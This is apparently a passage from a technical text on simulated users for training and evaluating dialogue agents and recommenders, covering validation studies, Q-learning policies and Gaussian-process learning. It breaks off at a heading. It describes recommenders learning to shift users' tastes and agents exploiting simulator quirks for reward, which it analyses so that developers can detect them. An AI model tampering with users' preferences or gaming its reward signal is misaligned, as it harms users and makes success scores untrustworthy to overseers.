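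Tampering is also hard to learn in practice, because a learning algorithm struggles to detect slow changes in users' behaviour among random variation in clicks. Ie and colleagues cite live experiments in which changes to advertising and to the variety of YouTube recommendations affected users' behaviour slowly, over months in the case of advertising. These experiments suggest that recommendations have lasting effects, though the experiments measured responses to adverts and engagement rather than opinions. In the chocolate and kale study, making the recommender keep to the same kind of content for several steps largely solved the detection problem, so better training methods could also make tampering easier to learn.

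A simulation can prove that a given algorithm and reward will lead to taste-changing behaviour if tastes follow a given rule, but not that real tastes follow that rule. If *η* is 0 in the gossip example, the user's taste never changes, and always showing gossip gets about 60 clicks instead of 87. The long-horizon recommender would then show cooking, just like the short-sighted one. If watching gossip made people tired of it, always showing gossip would get even fewer clicks.

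*Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that simulated users needn't be realistic to be useful, because deliberately extreme ones can reveal the range of a recommender's possible behaviour. A developer can use this approach to look for tampering by training the same recommender under several rules for how users' tastes change, including one where they stay fixed. If the recommender pushes users towards gossip under only one rule, the developer knows which assumption to check with real people.

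Ordinary logs are poor evidence of whether people's tastes have changed. A person may click on more gossip because they have come to like it, or because the app has started showing more of it. To separate the two, the developer could randomly assign some users to see more gossip for a few weeks, then show everyone the same lists and compare the two groups' choices.

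## Checking a simulator against real users

Developers can compare a simulated airline customer with real ones in four ways, and a simulator can pass one of these checks and fail another. They can give it a recorded conversation up to one of the customer's turns and compare its reply with what the customer wrote. They can compare many simulated conversations with many real ones, for instance by length. They can have it talk to an agent unlike any in its data and check whether it reacts as people do. If it also rates the agent, they can compare its ratings with those of real customers.

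### Single replies and whole populations

*Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) compared the bigram, Levin and Pietquin simulators with 697 recorded calls to four travel-booking systems. It scored individual replies by *precision*, the share of the simulated caller's acts that the real caller also performed, and *recall*, the share of the real caller's acts that the simulator produced. On calls held back for testing, Pietquin's simulator had a precision of 40% and a recall of 33%, compared with 18% and 22% for the bigram model.

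These scores can rank simulators, but nobody knows what a perfect simulator would score. Two real callers with the same goal often answer the same question differently, so a person would also score below 100%.

Schatzmann, Georgila and Young generated 150 conversations with each simulator to compare simulated and real calls as groups. The average length of calls from Pietquin's simulator was within two turns of the real average, but the lengths varied too little. Levin's and Pietquin's simulated callers completed flight bookings more often than real callers and took longer to do so, perhaps because real callers hang up when progress is slow. The researchers concluded that simple statistics were enough to tell simulated dialogues from real ones. The original booking systems were not available, so the simulators talked to a newly written one, which may account for some of the difference between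 simulated and real calls.

They also warned against relying on any single statistic, because a simulator that always hangs up after the average number of turns would get a perfect score for average length. More recent work has the same two aims. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) distinguishes between imitating a particular person and covering a population, and *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) adapts measures from image generation to compare the full range of real and simulated behaviour.

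### Why a good simulator for training may be a poor one for testing

A simulator used for testing should produce the same score that real users would, while one used for training should reply as real users do. Suppose a simulated customer states its travel date more readily than real customers do, which makes the agent's job easier, but forgets to mention its bag more often, which makes the job harder. If the two errors cancel out, the agent completes as many bookings with the simulator as with people, and the test result is accurate. But an agent trained on this customer would learn that it doesn't need to ask for dates. Another simulated customer might reply as people do on almost every turn but never hang up. Most of its replies would be good practice for the agent, but the success rate in a test would be too high because the agent could complete bookings that real customers would have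 abandoned.

Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, therefore give the two uses separate objectives. For training, the simulated user should choose its actions as real users do. For testing, the agent's performance with the simulator should be within some tolerance *ε* of its performance with people:

$$|J(\pi, U_{\text{real}}) - J(\pi, U_{\text{sim}})| \le \varepsilon$$

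In one comparison, the simulator that behaved more like real users on both measures misestimated the success rate by 80 percentage points, while the other was off by 20. However, the researchers generated the success labels with a formula, using levels of patience and optimism that they had assigned. The experiment shows that behaving like real users and estimating the success rate accurately can conflict, but not how often they do.

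The quality of the assistant a simulator trains is also a more direct sign of a good training simulator than how closely it behaves like real users. Suh and colleagues found that only some measures of textual similarity appeared to indicate the assistant's quality.

### People and 31 simulators on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 language models with 451 human participants on τ-bench's 165 tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The participants lived in the United States and formed three groups that each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also compare the human groups with each other.

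They measured four dimensions of behaviour, mostly by searching for words and text patterns. *Communication style* includes politeness and the length of messages. *Information pattern* is how much the customer reveals and how early. *Clarification* covers questions, hesitation and certainty. *Error reaction* covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.

Each measure gives an average for the simulator, *M*, and one for people, *H*. The *Dice score* compares them:

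$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

If the simulated customers average 2 and people average 6, the score is 100 × 4/8 = 50. In the study, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7. The score depends only on the ratio between the two figures, so a small difference in rare behaviour can lower it sharply. On a subset of 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, so the score is 0.

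The *calibration error* measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues first sorted the tasks into five bins by difficulty. The error is the average gap in success rates, weighted by the share of tasks in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\, \left|\hat{p}_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat{p}_{\text{human}}(b)\right|$$

where *S<sub>b</sub>* is the set of tasks in bin *b*, *N* is the number of tasks and each *p̂* is a success rate. An invented example with two bins shows why the sorting matters.

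| Tasks | Share of tasks | Success with simulator | Success with people | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 60% | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Hard | 40% | 25% | 40% | 15 points |

The overall success rate is 64% with both, but the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12.

The *User-Sim Index* is the average of six scores out of 100: the four behavioural dimensions, the agreement between simulated and human ratings, and 100 × (1 − ECE). The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of them with one another.

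More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, lower than the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8. UserLM scored only 62.0, even though it predicted real users' writing very well. Its messages averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, compared with 2.6 in people's messages, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

Many simulators gave away information too early, which researchers call *front-loading*. On the 50-task subset, GPT-5-mini wrote 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human customer typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, later wasn't sure which order it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three.

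The simulated customers were also too cooperative. In another task, the agent found the wrong reservation. The human customer kept saying so, but GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized for its confusion and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong trip. Habits like these may help explain why simulated customers inflate success rates.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to correct these habits by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did and used even more dashes. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

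### How far to trust the index

The Dice score compares averages and ignores spread, so a simulated customer that always writes 10 words per message gets a perfect score even if half of real customers write 2 and the other half write 18.

The choice to weight the six scores equally also affects which simulator comes first. Zhou, Sun and colleagues are most cautious about the error reaction score, because it counts frustrated words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent has made a mistake. Averaging only the other five scores would put Llama 4 Maverick first with 75.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 fourth with 73.7.

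The total index can hide good scores as well as bad ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as the error between groups of people, but its total index was only 60.3 because it behaved so differently from people. A developer who only wanted a realistic success rate for this agent might reasonably choose it over DeepSeek-V3.1, whose calibration error was 0.119.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove participants who played their role badly or answered the survey carelessly, which may have made the human conversations tidier than those of real users. One of the researchers checked 51 conversations by hand and considered 40 acceptable, but GPT-5 had rejected six of those 40. If GPT-5 tends to reject unusual but genuine behaviour, the comparison underestimates how much people vary.

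A larger problem is that the participants were playing assigned customers. Someone told to book a flight to Seattle doesn't decide halfway through that the trip isn't worth the money. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's sales agent and its real customers, 793 of whom went on to pay. At several points in a conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message based on everything up to that point. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

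Simulated messages showed more interest than real ones, by an average of 0.09 points for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 points for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for their simulated versions. Telling the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested reduced the average error by four-fifths, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed because the simulated buyers became less interested too.

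This is a single-author study of one service, and language models did all the rating. It also tests less than its title suggests. Chen examined only points where the real customer had replied, so the test can't measure how often a simulator keeps talking when a real customer would have gone silent.

Another way to test such measures is to break a simulator on purpose and check whether its score falls. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues did this with ten faults, such as replacing the user's goal, ending the conversation early or approving broken work. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six. Their combined scores were even higher for simulated users that approved broken work than for the unmodified ones. None of the three detected a simulated user that was more lenient with one agent, although this changed how the agents ranked.

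The researchers also tried using the Sim2Real measures to filter out simulators with this favouritism. With a cut-off that let through 5% of the faulty sets of conversations, the measures kept only 10% of the sound ones. A new set of measures by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues kept 98% and detected all ten faults. It may work less well on faults its designers did not anticipate.

### A helpful recommender and an unhelpful one

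Developers often want to test an agent that behaves differently from the one in their recordings. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) studied how simulated users handle such a change. They built two versions of a conversational clothes recommender at Google, one good and one deliberately bad. The bad one had a worse search engine, subtly misread requests and kept bringing up irrelevant facts.

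The 897 paid participants had 4,146 conversations, about 80% of them with the good recommender, and didn't know there were two recommenders. They were told to shop for themselves and could leave at any time. After each conversation, they reviewed it and recorded how they had felt at each turn. Satisfaction averaged 0.38 with the good recommender and 0.23 with the bad one, while frustration averaged 0.06 and 0.16. People accepted about 11% fewer recommendations from the bad one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

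In *counterfactual validation*, the developer builds a simulator from conversations with one system, has it talk to a different system, and compares it with people who used the second system. Meshi and colleagues tested three Gemini models as simulators. The first was prompted, the second received three similar human conversations as examples before each message, and the third was fine-tuned. The examples and the fine-tuning data came only from conversations with the good recommender.

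The table gives the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* between simulated and real users of the bad recommender. A distance of 0.87 for the number of turns means that, after some number of turns, the percentage of conversations that have ended differs by 87 points between simulated and real users. The last column compares two groups of real users of the good recommender.

| Measure | Prompted | With examples | Fine-tuned | People and people |
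| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Words written by the user | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Preferences stated | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Recommendations accepted | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Both simulators that used human conversations were closer to people than the prompted one on most of the 11 measures. Meshi and colleagues' figures show that the fine-tuned simulator was closer to people than the version with examples on eight measures, although they write that the version with examples adapted better. In *ConvApparel*, a summary for Google Research, Meshi and Goldman (2026) write that the prompted simulator remained unnaturally polite and patient with the bad recommender.

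However, a small distance doesn't prove that a simulator reacts as people do. Suppose people accept 60% of the good recommender's suggestions and 50% of the bad one's. A simulator that accepts 50% from both would match people exactly on the bad recommender, even though it doesn't react to the drop in quality. One that accepts 80% and then 70% would show the same 10-point drop as people but score worse on distance. Developers should also compare how much simulators and people change between the two recommenders. Meshi and colleagues report that the two simulators built on human conversations became more frustrated and accepted fewer suggestions with the bad recommender, but a judge model estimated the frustration. They also tested only one kind of bad recommender, so the simulators might react less realistically to others, such as a repetitive or pushy one.

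Even the fine-tuned simulator was easy to recognize. A discriminator trained with examples from all three simulators classified 99% of new conversations correctly, and a simple program that used only individual words and word pairs classified 92% correctly. But a discriminator trained on the prompted simulator's conversations labeled 96% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human. A simulator can therefore appear human because the discriminator was trained on a different one.

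### Whether a simulated user judges as people do

Language models tend to rate agents more generously than people do. In the Sim2Real study, GPT-5.1 and the human participants rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings of whether the agent seemed human-like ("no", "partially" or "yes") were more than one step higher on average. Its ratings of whether the customer would use the agent again were 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. But it was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the task had succeeded.

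τ-bench's automatic check disagreed with people too. Of the conversations that failed it, participants considered 70.6% successful. This doesn't prove that the check was wrong, because a customer can't see whether the agent changed the database correctly.

The *ConvApparel* participants rated their own experience, so Meshi and colleagues could test whether anyone else can judge it from the text. The rank correlation between a judge model's satisfaction ratings and the users' own was only 0.17. Human annotators did no better, at 0.16, but their ratings correlated at 0.58 with the judge model's. A judge model that agrees with annotators may therefore still misjudge how users felt. The model tested correctly rated the good recommender higher than the bad one but exaggerated the difference, so a developer using it could overestimate how much a new version improves on the old one.

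Judge models can also compare simulated users with real ones. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), a judge model scored pairs of simulated conversations by how faithful they were to a real user. It agreed with a human's choice in 80.5% of cases when its two scores differed by one point, and in 97.4% when they differed by three or more. Small differences in such scores are therefore weak evidence for choosing one simulator over another.

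### A checking procedure

Before building a simulated airline customer, the developer should set aside some real customers and use their conversations only for the final check. Setting aside whole customers is better than setting aside individual conversations, because a simulator can learn a person's habits from one conversation and reproduce them in another. Where possible, these should be customers with their own reasons to travel, including some who left without booking.

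The developer should then split the held-out customers into two groups and compare them. This shows how closely a simulator can realistically be expected to match real customers, and how much of a difference could be due to chance. In *ConvApparel*, two groups of people using the same recommender differed significantly on one of 11 measures, which is unsurprising with so many tests. Small samples can also hide real differences. With 100 human conversations, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a failure to find a difference doesn't show that the simulator is accurate.

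Next, the developer should compare the simulator with people on single replies, on the average and spread of each behaviour, and on success rates for easy and hard tasks. If the simulator will rate the agent, the developer should separately compare its ratings with people's. The developer should also separate the results for customers who booked from those for customers who left, and have someone read a sample of conversations for wrong goals or ignored requirements. Giving the simulator a deliberate fault, such as accepting any flight, tests whether the measures can detect it.

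A developer can determine before a test how large an error in the success rate would change their decision. No such threshold exists yet for training, and Meshi and Goldman call it an open question how realistic the simulated users need to be.

The developer also has to repeat the check when the agent changes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reran five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the simulators' ranking stayed largely the same. But their human conversations were still with GPT-5.2, so the rerun doesn't show how people would have behaved with the new agent. If the airline's next agent asks for the date, time and baggage all at once, the developer needs a new sample of conversations between people and that agent, covering both easy and difficult bookings.

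## Training a dialogue policy against a statistical simulator

In the early 2000s, researchers who trained a dialogue policy on a simulated caller usually tested it on the same caller. In a 2005 experiment, Schatzmann and colleagues trained a separate flight-booking policy on each of the bigram, Levin and Pietquin simulators, then tested every policy on all three.

### Learning to book a flight

The system has to obtain and confirm four slots: the origin, destination, date and time. Each is unknown, known or confirmed, which gives 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 states. On every turn, the system can request each slot, confirm it explicitly ("Did you say Seattle?"), confirm it implicitly by mentioning it in passing ("A flight to Seattle"), or leave it out, which gives 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 combinations. Removing the turn that leaves out all four slots and adding the option to hang up keeps the total at 256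 actions, so there are 20,736 pairs of state and action.

Schatzmann and colleagues blocked pointless state-action pairs, such as confirming a slot that is still unknown or requesting one that is already known, leaving 1,296 pairs. The policy still had to learn when to confirm a slot, which kind of confirmation to use and how many slots to handle at once. It earned 20 points for a completed booking and lost 1 point for each system action. Partial bookings earned nothing, because the researchers didn't want the reward to contain hints about how to complete the task.

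The learning algorithm was *Q-learning*, which stores a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each pair. This number estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing the best-rated actions afterwards. After each action, the algorithm updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward for the action, *s'* is the state that follows the caller's reply, and *γ* is the discount factor, which was 0.9. The learning rate *α* determines how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

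Suppose the system asks for the date and time, and the current estimate of that action's value is 5. The system loses 1 point for asking, and the caller's reply leads to a state where the best action has an estimated value of 8. The new evidence is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate moves halfway from 5 to 6.2, so it becomes 5.6. Over repeated updates, the reward for a completed booking raises the estimates for the questions that led to it.

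In the experiment, the learning rate was 100/(100 + *n*), where *n* is the number of visits to the state-action pair. It fell to 0.5 at the hundredth visit and kept falling, which let the estimates settle. Each policy trained for 100,000 cycles, and extending this to a million changed nothing. The estimated value of the best opening action was 9.01 with Pietquin's simulator, 7.43 with Levin's and 4.64 with the bigram model. With this reward and discount, these values correspond to bookings that take roughly five, six, and seven or eight system actions, respectively.

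### Testing each policy on the other simulators

The tests used the scoring scheme from the log-similarity check, in which the highest possible score is just under 200. The policy trained on the bigram simulator averaged 129.9 with that simulator. The best of the four hand-written booking systems had averaged 108.2 in its recorded calls with real people. The learned policy's score was 20% higher, but this may have been because the simulated callers were easier to deal with than the real ones.

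When the same policy was tested on the Pietquin simulator, its average score fell to 62.9. The policies trained on the Levin and Pietquin simulators did well on all three simulators. The three policies scored similarly on the bigram simulator, so a researcher who tested only on that one would have had no reason to prefer any of them.

The bigram policy did badly with other simulators because of how it confirmed details. In many states, it only confirmed slots implicitly and asked nothing, so its whole turn might be "A flight to Seattle". The bigram simulator often replied to such turns because it had learned from recordings in which callers spoke after system turns containing an implicit confirmation. It could not learn that people may say nothing when the confirmation comes on its own. The Levin and Pietquin simulators were much less likely to reply, especially if the detail was correct.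 When they didn't, the policy repeated its confirmation for several turns and lost a point each time.

All three policies kept asking for too much after their opening request for all four slots. Averaged over all states, they requested more than 90% of the unknown slots in a single turn, compared with 24 to 43% for the hand-written systems. Asking for everything was a good strategy in the simulation because a question lost the system one point whether it covered one slot or four, and none of the simulators became harder to understand or more likely to hang up when the system asked for too much.

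Testing across simulators exposed the confirmation habit because two of the simulated callers reacted to it differently from the third, but it couldn't expose the over-asking because all three simulators had the same flaw. Schatzmann and colleagues concluded that a policy trained on a good simulator also works on a poor one. This holds for their three simulators, but the Pietquin policy did well on all three and its opening question was still unsuitable for real callers.

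### The 2007 system and its trial with people

The 2005 system treated each slot as simply known or unknown, although a speech recognizer is often wrong. The tourist-information system that Schatzmann and colleagues trained in 2007 instead kept a probability distribution over dialogue states, called a *belief*. Thomson, Schatzmann and colleagues, in *Training a real-world POMDP-based Dialogue System*, describe how the system updates the belief *b* after taking action *a* and receiving the recognizer's output *o*:

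$$b'(s') = k\, P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid a, s)\, b(s)$$

The sum is the predicted probability of each state *s'* after the action. The system multiplies this by the probability of getting the output *o* in that state, and *k* makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose the system assigns a 60% probability to the caller wanting a wine bar and 40% to a beer bar. It asks "A wine bar?" and the recognizer returns "no", which it does 80% of the time when the caller wants a beer bar and 10% of the time when the caller wants a wine bar. If the caller's goal hasn't changed, multiplying each initial probability by the corresponding rate gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for beer and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for wine. The probability of beer therefore rises to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.06), or 84%.

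Because a table can't have a row for every possible belief, the system reduced each belief to five features, including the probabilities of the two most likely hypotheses and the number of matching venues. It stored estimates for a grid of typical situations and added the current situation whenever nothing on the grid was close enough to it. The estimate for an action was the average return of the dialogues in which the system had taken that action in that situation.

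The system started with random actions and trained on 60,000 dialogues with the agenda-based simulator, whose probabilities the researchers had set by hand. The reward was again 20 points for success minus one per turn, and the average reward levelled off at about 14 after roughly 25,000 dialogues. This phase had no recognition errors. In further training, Thomson and colleagues changed 5% of the concept words at random.

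Forty people then each used the system to find four venues in a fictitious town. The recognizer got 29.8% of their words wrong. This isn't directly comparable with the 5% error rate in training, because not every wrong word changes the meaning, but the real users were probably harder to understand than the simulated ones. The system recommended a correct venue in 145 of the 160 dialogues (90.6%) and took 5.59 turns on average.

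This definition of success covers only the venue. Thomson and colleagues print a dialogue in which the system recommends the right hotel. When the caller asks for its phone number, the system says that the hotel has five stars and is near the park, and it gives the number only when the caller asks again. The dialogue would have counted as a success even if the caller had never got the number.

The trial showed that a policy trained entirely on a hand-set simulator can work with people, which earlier research with such simulators had not tested. But the participants used only this policy. A hand-written policy with the same belief tracking, or a policy trained on a simpler simulator, might have found the right venue just as often, so we can't tell from the 90.6% how much the training or the agenda contributed. Schatzmann and colleagues acknowledge that the policy is not necessarily optimal.

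### A trial that compared two policies

*Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications* (Rieser and Lemon, 2011) included the comparison that the 2007 trial lacked. Rieser and Lemon wanted a policy for an in-car music player that would decide when to stop asking questions and how many songs to list. Since no such system existed, six people secretly played its part in conversations with 21 participants. Rieser and Lemon used recordings of these conversations to build the simulators, the reward and a baseline policy that imitated the average human operator. They trained the new policy in about 20,000 dialogues with one simulator and tested it with another.

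Seventeen people then used both policies for a total of 204 dialogues. They rated the trained policy higher on every question, for instance 5.5 compared with 4.8 for how easy the task was. The trained policy displayed an average of 9 songs, compared with 52 for the baseline.

| Policy | Average reward in simulation | Average reward with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | 44 | 38 |
| Imitating the operators | −1,741 | −628 |

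The simulation correctly predicted which policy people would do better with, and its estimate for the trained policy was close. But it overstated the difference between the two policies almost threefold. One reason is that real users tended to start with their most specific detail, such as the song title, whereas simulated users usually supplied whatever the system asked for. This made little difference to the trained policy but let the baseline skip many questions.

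The baseline was also easy to beat, because it had no limit on the length of a list and once displayed 283 songs in the simulation. The participants typed their requests, so the trial doesn't show how either policy would perform with speech recognition errors. The trial is good evidence that training in simulation can improve on imitating people, but weaker evidence that it can improve on a carefully designed policy.

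### Neural policies and six simulators

In the 2010s, researchers replaced the tables of values with neural networks, an approach called *deep reinforcement learning*. A network can estimate values for situations it has never encountered and can learn its own representation of the dialogue from users' words. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to reduce the practice these policies needed. Some researchers first trained the policy to imitate expert dialogues. Others trained a model of the user on a small number of real conversations and used it to generate more. Still others let the system and the user learn together as two agents. But most policies still trained against a rule-based simulator.

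In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) tested how much the choice of simulator mattered. They built six simulated users for restaurant search and trained one policy on each. Three simulators chose their dialogue acts with an agenda and three with a neural network trained on recorded conversations. The simulators' wording came from templates, real users' sentences or a neural network.

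Ten volunteers rated the simulators by reading their dialogues with a hand-written system. For each trained policy, 100 crowd workers talked with it and reported whether it had solved their problem. An answer of "partially" counted as half.

| Simulator used for training | Readers' rating of simulator | Success with own simulator | Average success with all six | Solved, according to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
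| Agenda, templates | 4.50 | 98% | 82% | 81% |
| Agenda, real sentences | 3.74 | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 3.36 | 98% | 88% | 90% |
| Network, templates | 4.74 | 98% | 62% | 78% |
| Network, real sentences | 4.01 | 97% | 57% | 82% |
| Network, wording and acts together | 2.64 | 80% | 46% | 61% |

The simulator that readers liked best produced one of the worst policies. Success with the training simulator was also misleading. The policy in the last row did badly everywhere, but among the others, the one with the lowest success on its own simulator did best with people. The average over all six simulators was a better guide to success with people, though it greatly underestimated two of the policies. The human results have margins of error of five to seven percentage points, so the two best policies are effectively tied.

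Shi and colleagues attributed the weakness of the network-based simulators to the conversation paths they left out. These simulators mostly followed the common paths in the recordings and rarely asked whether there was anything else, a question for which the agenda-based simulators had an explicit rule. Policies trained on the network-based simulators succeeded in only 20 to 36% of conversations with the agenda-based ones. Policies trained on the agenda-based simulators succeeded in 77 to 99% of conversations with the network-based ones.

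The simulator's wording also affected the results. The policy trained on the agenda simulator with templates succeeded 97.5% of the time with that simulator, but only 54% of the time when the same agenda used real people's sentences. Readers had rated the template version higher, partly because its sentences were more fluent, but the templates gave the policy little practice with the variety of real language.

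### Learning directly from callers

Statistical simulators were necessary partly because the learning algorithms needed tens of thousands of dialogues. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues reduced this to a few hundred by modelling the *Q*-values with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model which assumes that similar situations have similar values. One dialogue therefore provides information about many situations. The model also estimates how uncertain each value is. To choose an action, the system draws a random value from each action's distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. It keeps testing actions that might be good but rarely repeats one that has clearly failed, so callers encounter fewer of the worst actions.

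The system learned from crowd workers who telephoned to find pubs and restaurants in Cambridge. It started with random actions. When one early caller asked whether a pub allowed children, the system gave the pub's phone number, and when the caller said goodbye, it asked the caller to confirm a search for a French restaurant. After 680 dialogues, its success rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of a policy trained on a simulator.

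Gašić and colleagues continued the experiment to 2,960 dialogues with 252 callers and found that the reward was unreliable. Callers pressed 1 for success or 0 for failure, and they reported success in 57% of the dialogues in which the system had not provided everything the task required. With a more competent policy, trained on the simulator, they did so in 68%. Some callers had forgotten or confused parts of their task. In simulated tests, making 30% of the rewards wrong harmed learning much more than errors in understanding the user did.

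*On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, by Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, reports a later experiment in which the system learned only from dialogues where the caller's rating agreed with an automatic check of the task. This filter kept 1,081 of the first 1,274 dialogues. The researchers then tested three policies on about 400 new calls each.

| Training | Success with people |
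| --- | --- |
| About 1,000 dialogues with people | 96.8% |
| 10,000 simulated dialogues | 93.5% |
| 100,000 simulated dialogues | 91.2% |

The policy trained with people did better than both simulator-trained policies, by more than chance would easily explain. It may have had an advantage because its training and test callers came from the same crowdsourcing service and had the same kind of task. Gašić and colleagues suggest that the policy trained on 100,000 simulated dialogues had overfitted to its simulator. This is plausible, but the 2.3-point difference between the two simulator-trained policies could be due to chance.

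The automatic check requires knowing what the caller wanted. Researchers know this when they assign the task, but the operators of a real service usually don't. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) therefore trained a model to predict whether a dialogue succeeded, alongside the policy. To reduce the number of ratings needed and the effect of unreliable ones, they used active learning, in which the system selects the dialogues to be rated.

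A policy could also be trained first with simulated users and then with real ones. *Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning* (2016) compared a system that started from a policy trained on 5,000 simulated dialogues and then learned from people with one that learned from people from the beginning. Users of the first system avoided the poor early performance that users of the second experienced. *Sample-efficient Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Data for Dialogue Management* (2017) used supervised learning before reinforcement learning.

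### Why hand-made acts and slots were a limit

Learning from people made the simulator less necessary, but someone still had to list everything the system could say or ask about. In the 2005 design, each extra slot multiplies the number of states by three and the number of actions by four. Going from four slots to eight therefore raises the number of state-action pairs from 20,736 to about 430 million, or 1.7 million after blocking the pointless pairs.

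Gaussian processes and neural networks handle large numbers of situations better, but they can't add an action that is missing from the list. The policies of Shi and colleagues chose among six acts, such as presenting a restaurant or asking for reservation details, so training couldn't teach them to explain why they had recommended a restaurant. The simulated users had only seven acts and would never have asked for an explanation. Kwan and colleagues also report the objection that writing a separate set of acts for every subject becomes impractical as a system covers more subjects.

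Shi and colleagues could have removed the list by letting the policy choose individual words, but they decided against this because earlier attempts had led to degenerate behaviour. A reward for completing a booking depends little on the wording, so a policy can learn to complete the task in language that no longer makes sense. Language-model assistants can already write fluently before they train with simulated users, so developers no longer have to list the possible actions in advance.

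## Finding out whether a policy exploits its simulator

A language-model agent can write almost anything, so training can move it towards replies that work on its simulated customer and on nobody else. The training algorithm raises the agent's score in simulation, which is the sum of its score with real users and the simulator's error for that agent:

$$J(\pi, U_{\text{sim}}) = J(\pi, U_{\text{real}}) + e(\pi)$$

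An agent can raise its total reward by getting better at finding flights, or by finding a phrase that makes the simulated customer give its date, baggage needs and budget all at once. The algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two, and the phrase may be easier to learn. *Simulator exploitation* means gaining reward from a simulator's quirks without serving real users better.

Even choosing between finished agents by their simulated scores tends to favour those that the simulator overrates. For example, if 100 agents each completed 70% of bookings with real customers, and the simulator's errors spread their simulated scores around 70% with a standard deviation of five points, the highest simulated score would typically be about 82%. The agent with that score would be no better than the others. Training selects for overrated behaviour much more strongly, because every update moves the agent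 towards whatever scored well in the latest conversations.

### How much a small error can matter

The *total variation distance* between simulated and real users is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of replies. If real customers refuse an offer 10% of the time, simulated ones refuse it 6% of the time, and they otherwise reply alike, the distance is 0.04. Suppose the distance is at most *ε* after every possible conversation so far. For conversations with *T* user replies, the success rates then differ by at most *Tε*:

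$$\left|J(\pi, U_{\text{real}}) - J(\pi, U_{\text{sim}})\right| \le T\varepsilon$$

To see why, suppose the same agent talks to a real and a simulated customer, making the same random choices with both, and the customers' replies match as often as their probabilities allow. While the two conversations are still identical, each new reply makes them diverge with probability at most *ε*, so the chance that they ever diverge is at most *Tε*. Only conversations that diverge can have different outcomes, so the success rates differ by at most *Tε*.

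An error of 0.04 over five replies therefore allows a difference of up to 20 percentage points. The actual difference can be nearly that large. If 4% of real customers hang up at each turn and simulated ones never do, an agent that otherwise always succeeds will score 100% in simulation and 0.96<sup>5</sup>, or about 82%, with people. When two agents are compared, the simulated score could be 20 points too low for the old agent and 20 points too high for the new one, so only a simulated improvement of more than 40 points would guarantee a real one.

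The bound requires a small error after *every* conversation, but developers usually measure the average error on conversations with an old agent. Suppose the old agent asked customers to accept two changes at once in only one turn out of 1,000, and the simulator gets every reply to this question completely wrong but all other replies right. Its average error on the old agent's conversations is 0.001, which seems to allow a difference of only half a point over five turns. If training then leads the new agent to ask this question every time, the error is 1 on every turn and the bound allows any difference. Training may well have this effect, because a simulated customer who wrongly accepts two changes at once makes the agent's job easier.

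The bound also assumes that something outside the conversation, such as the airline's database, determines success. If the user's rating is the reward, an agent can exploit how the user gives ratings, even when the simulator imitates people perfectly.

### Exploiting a reply pattern

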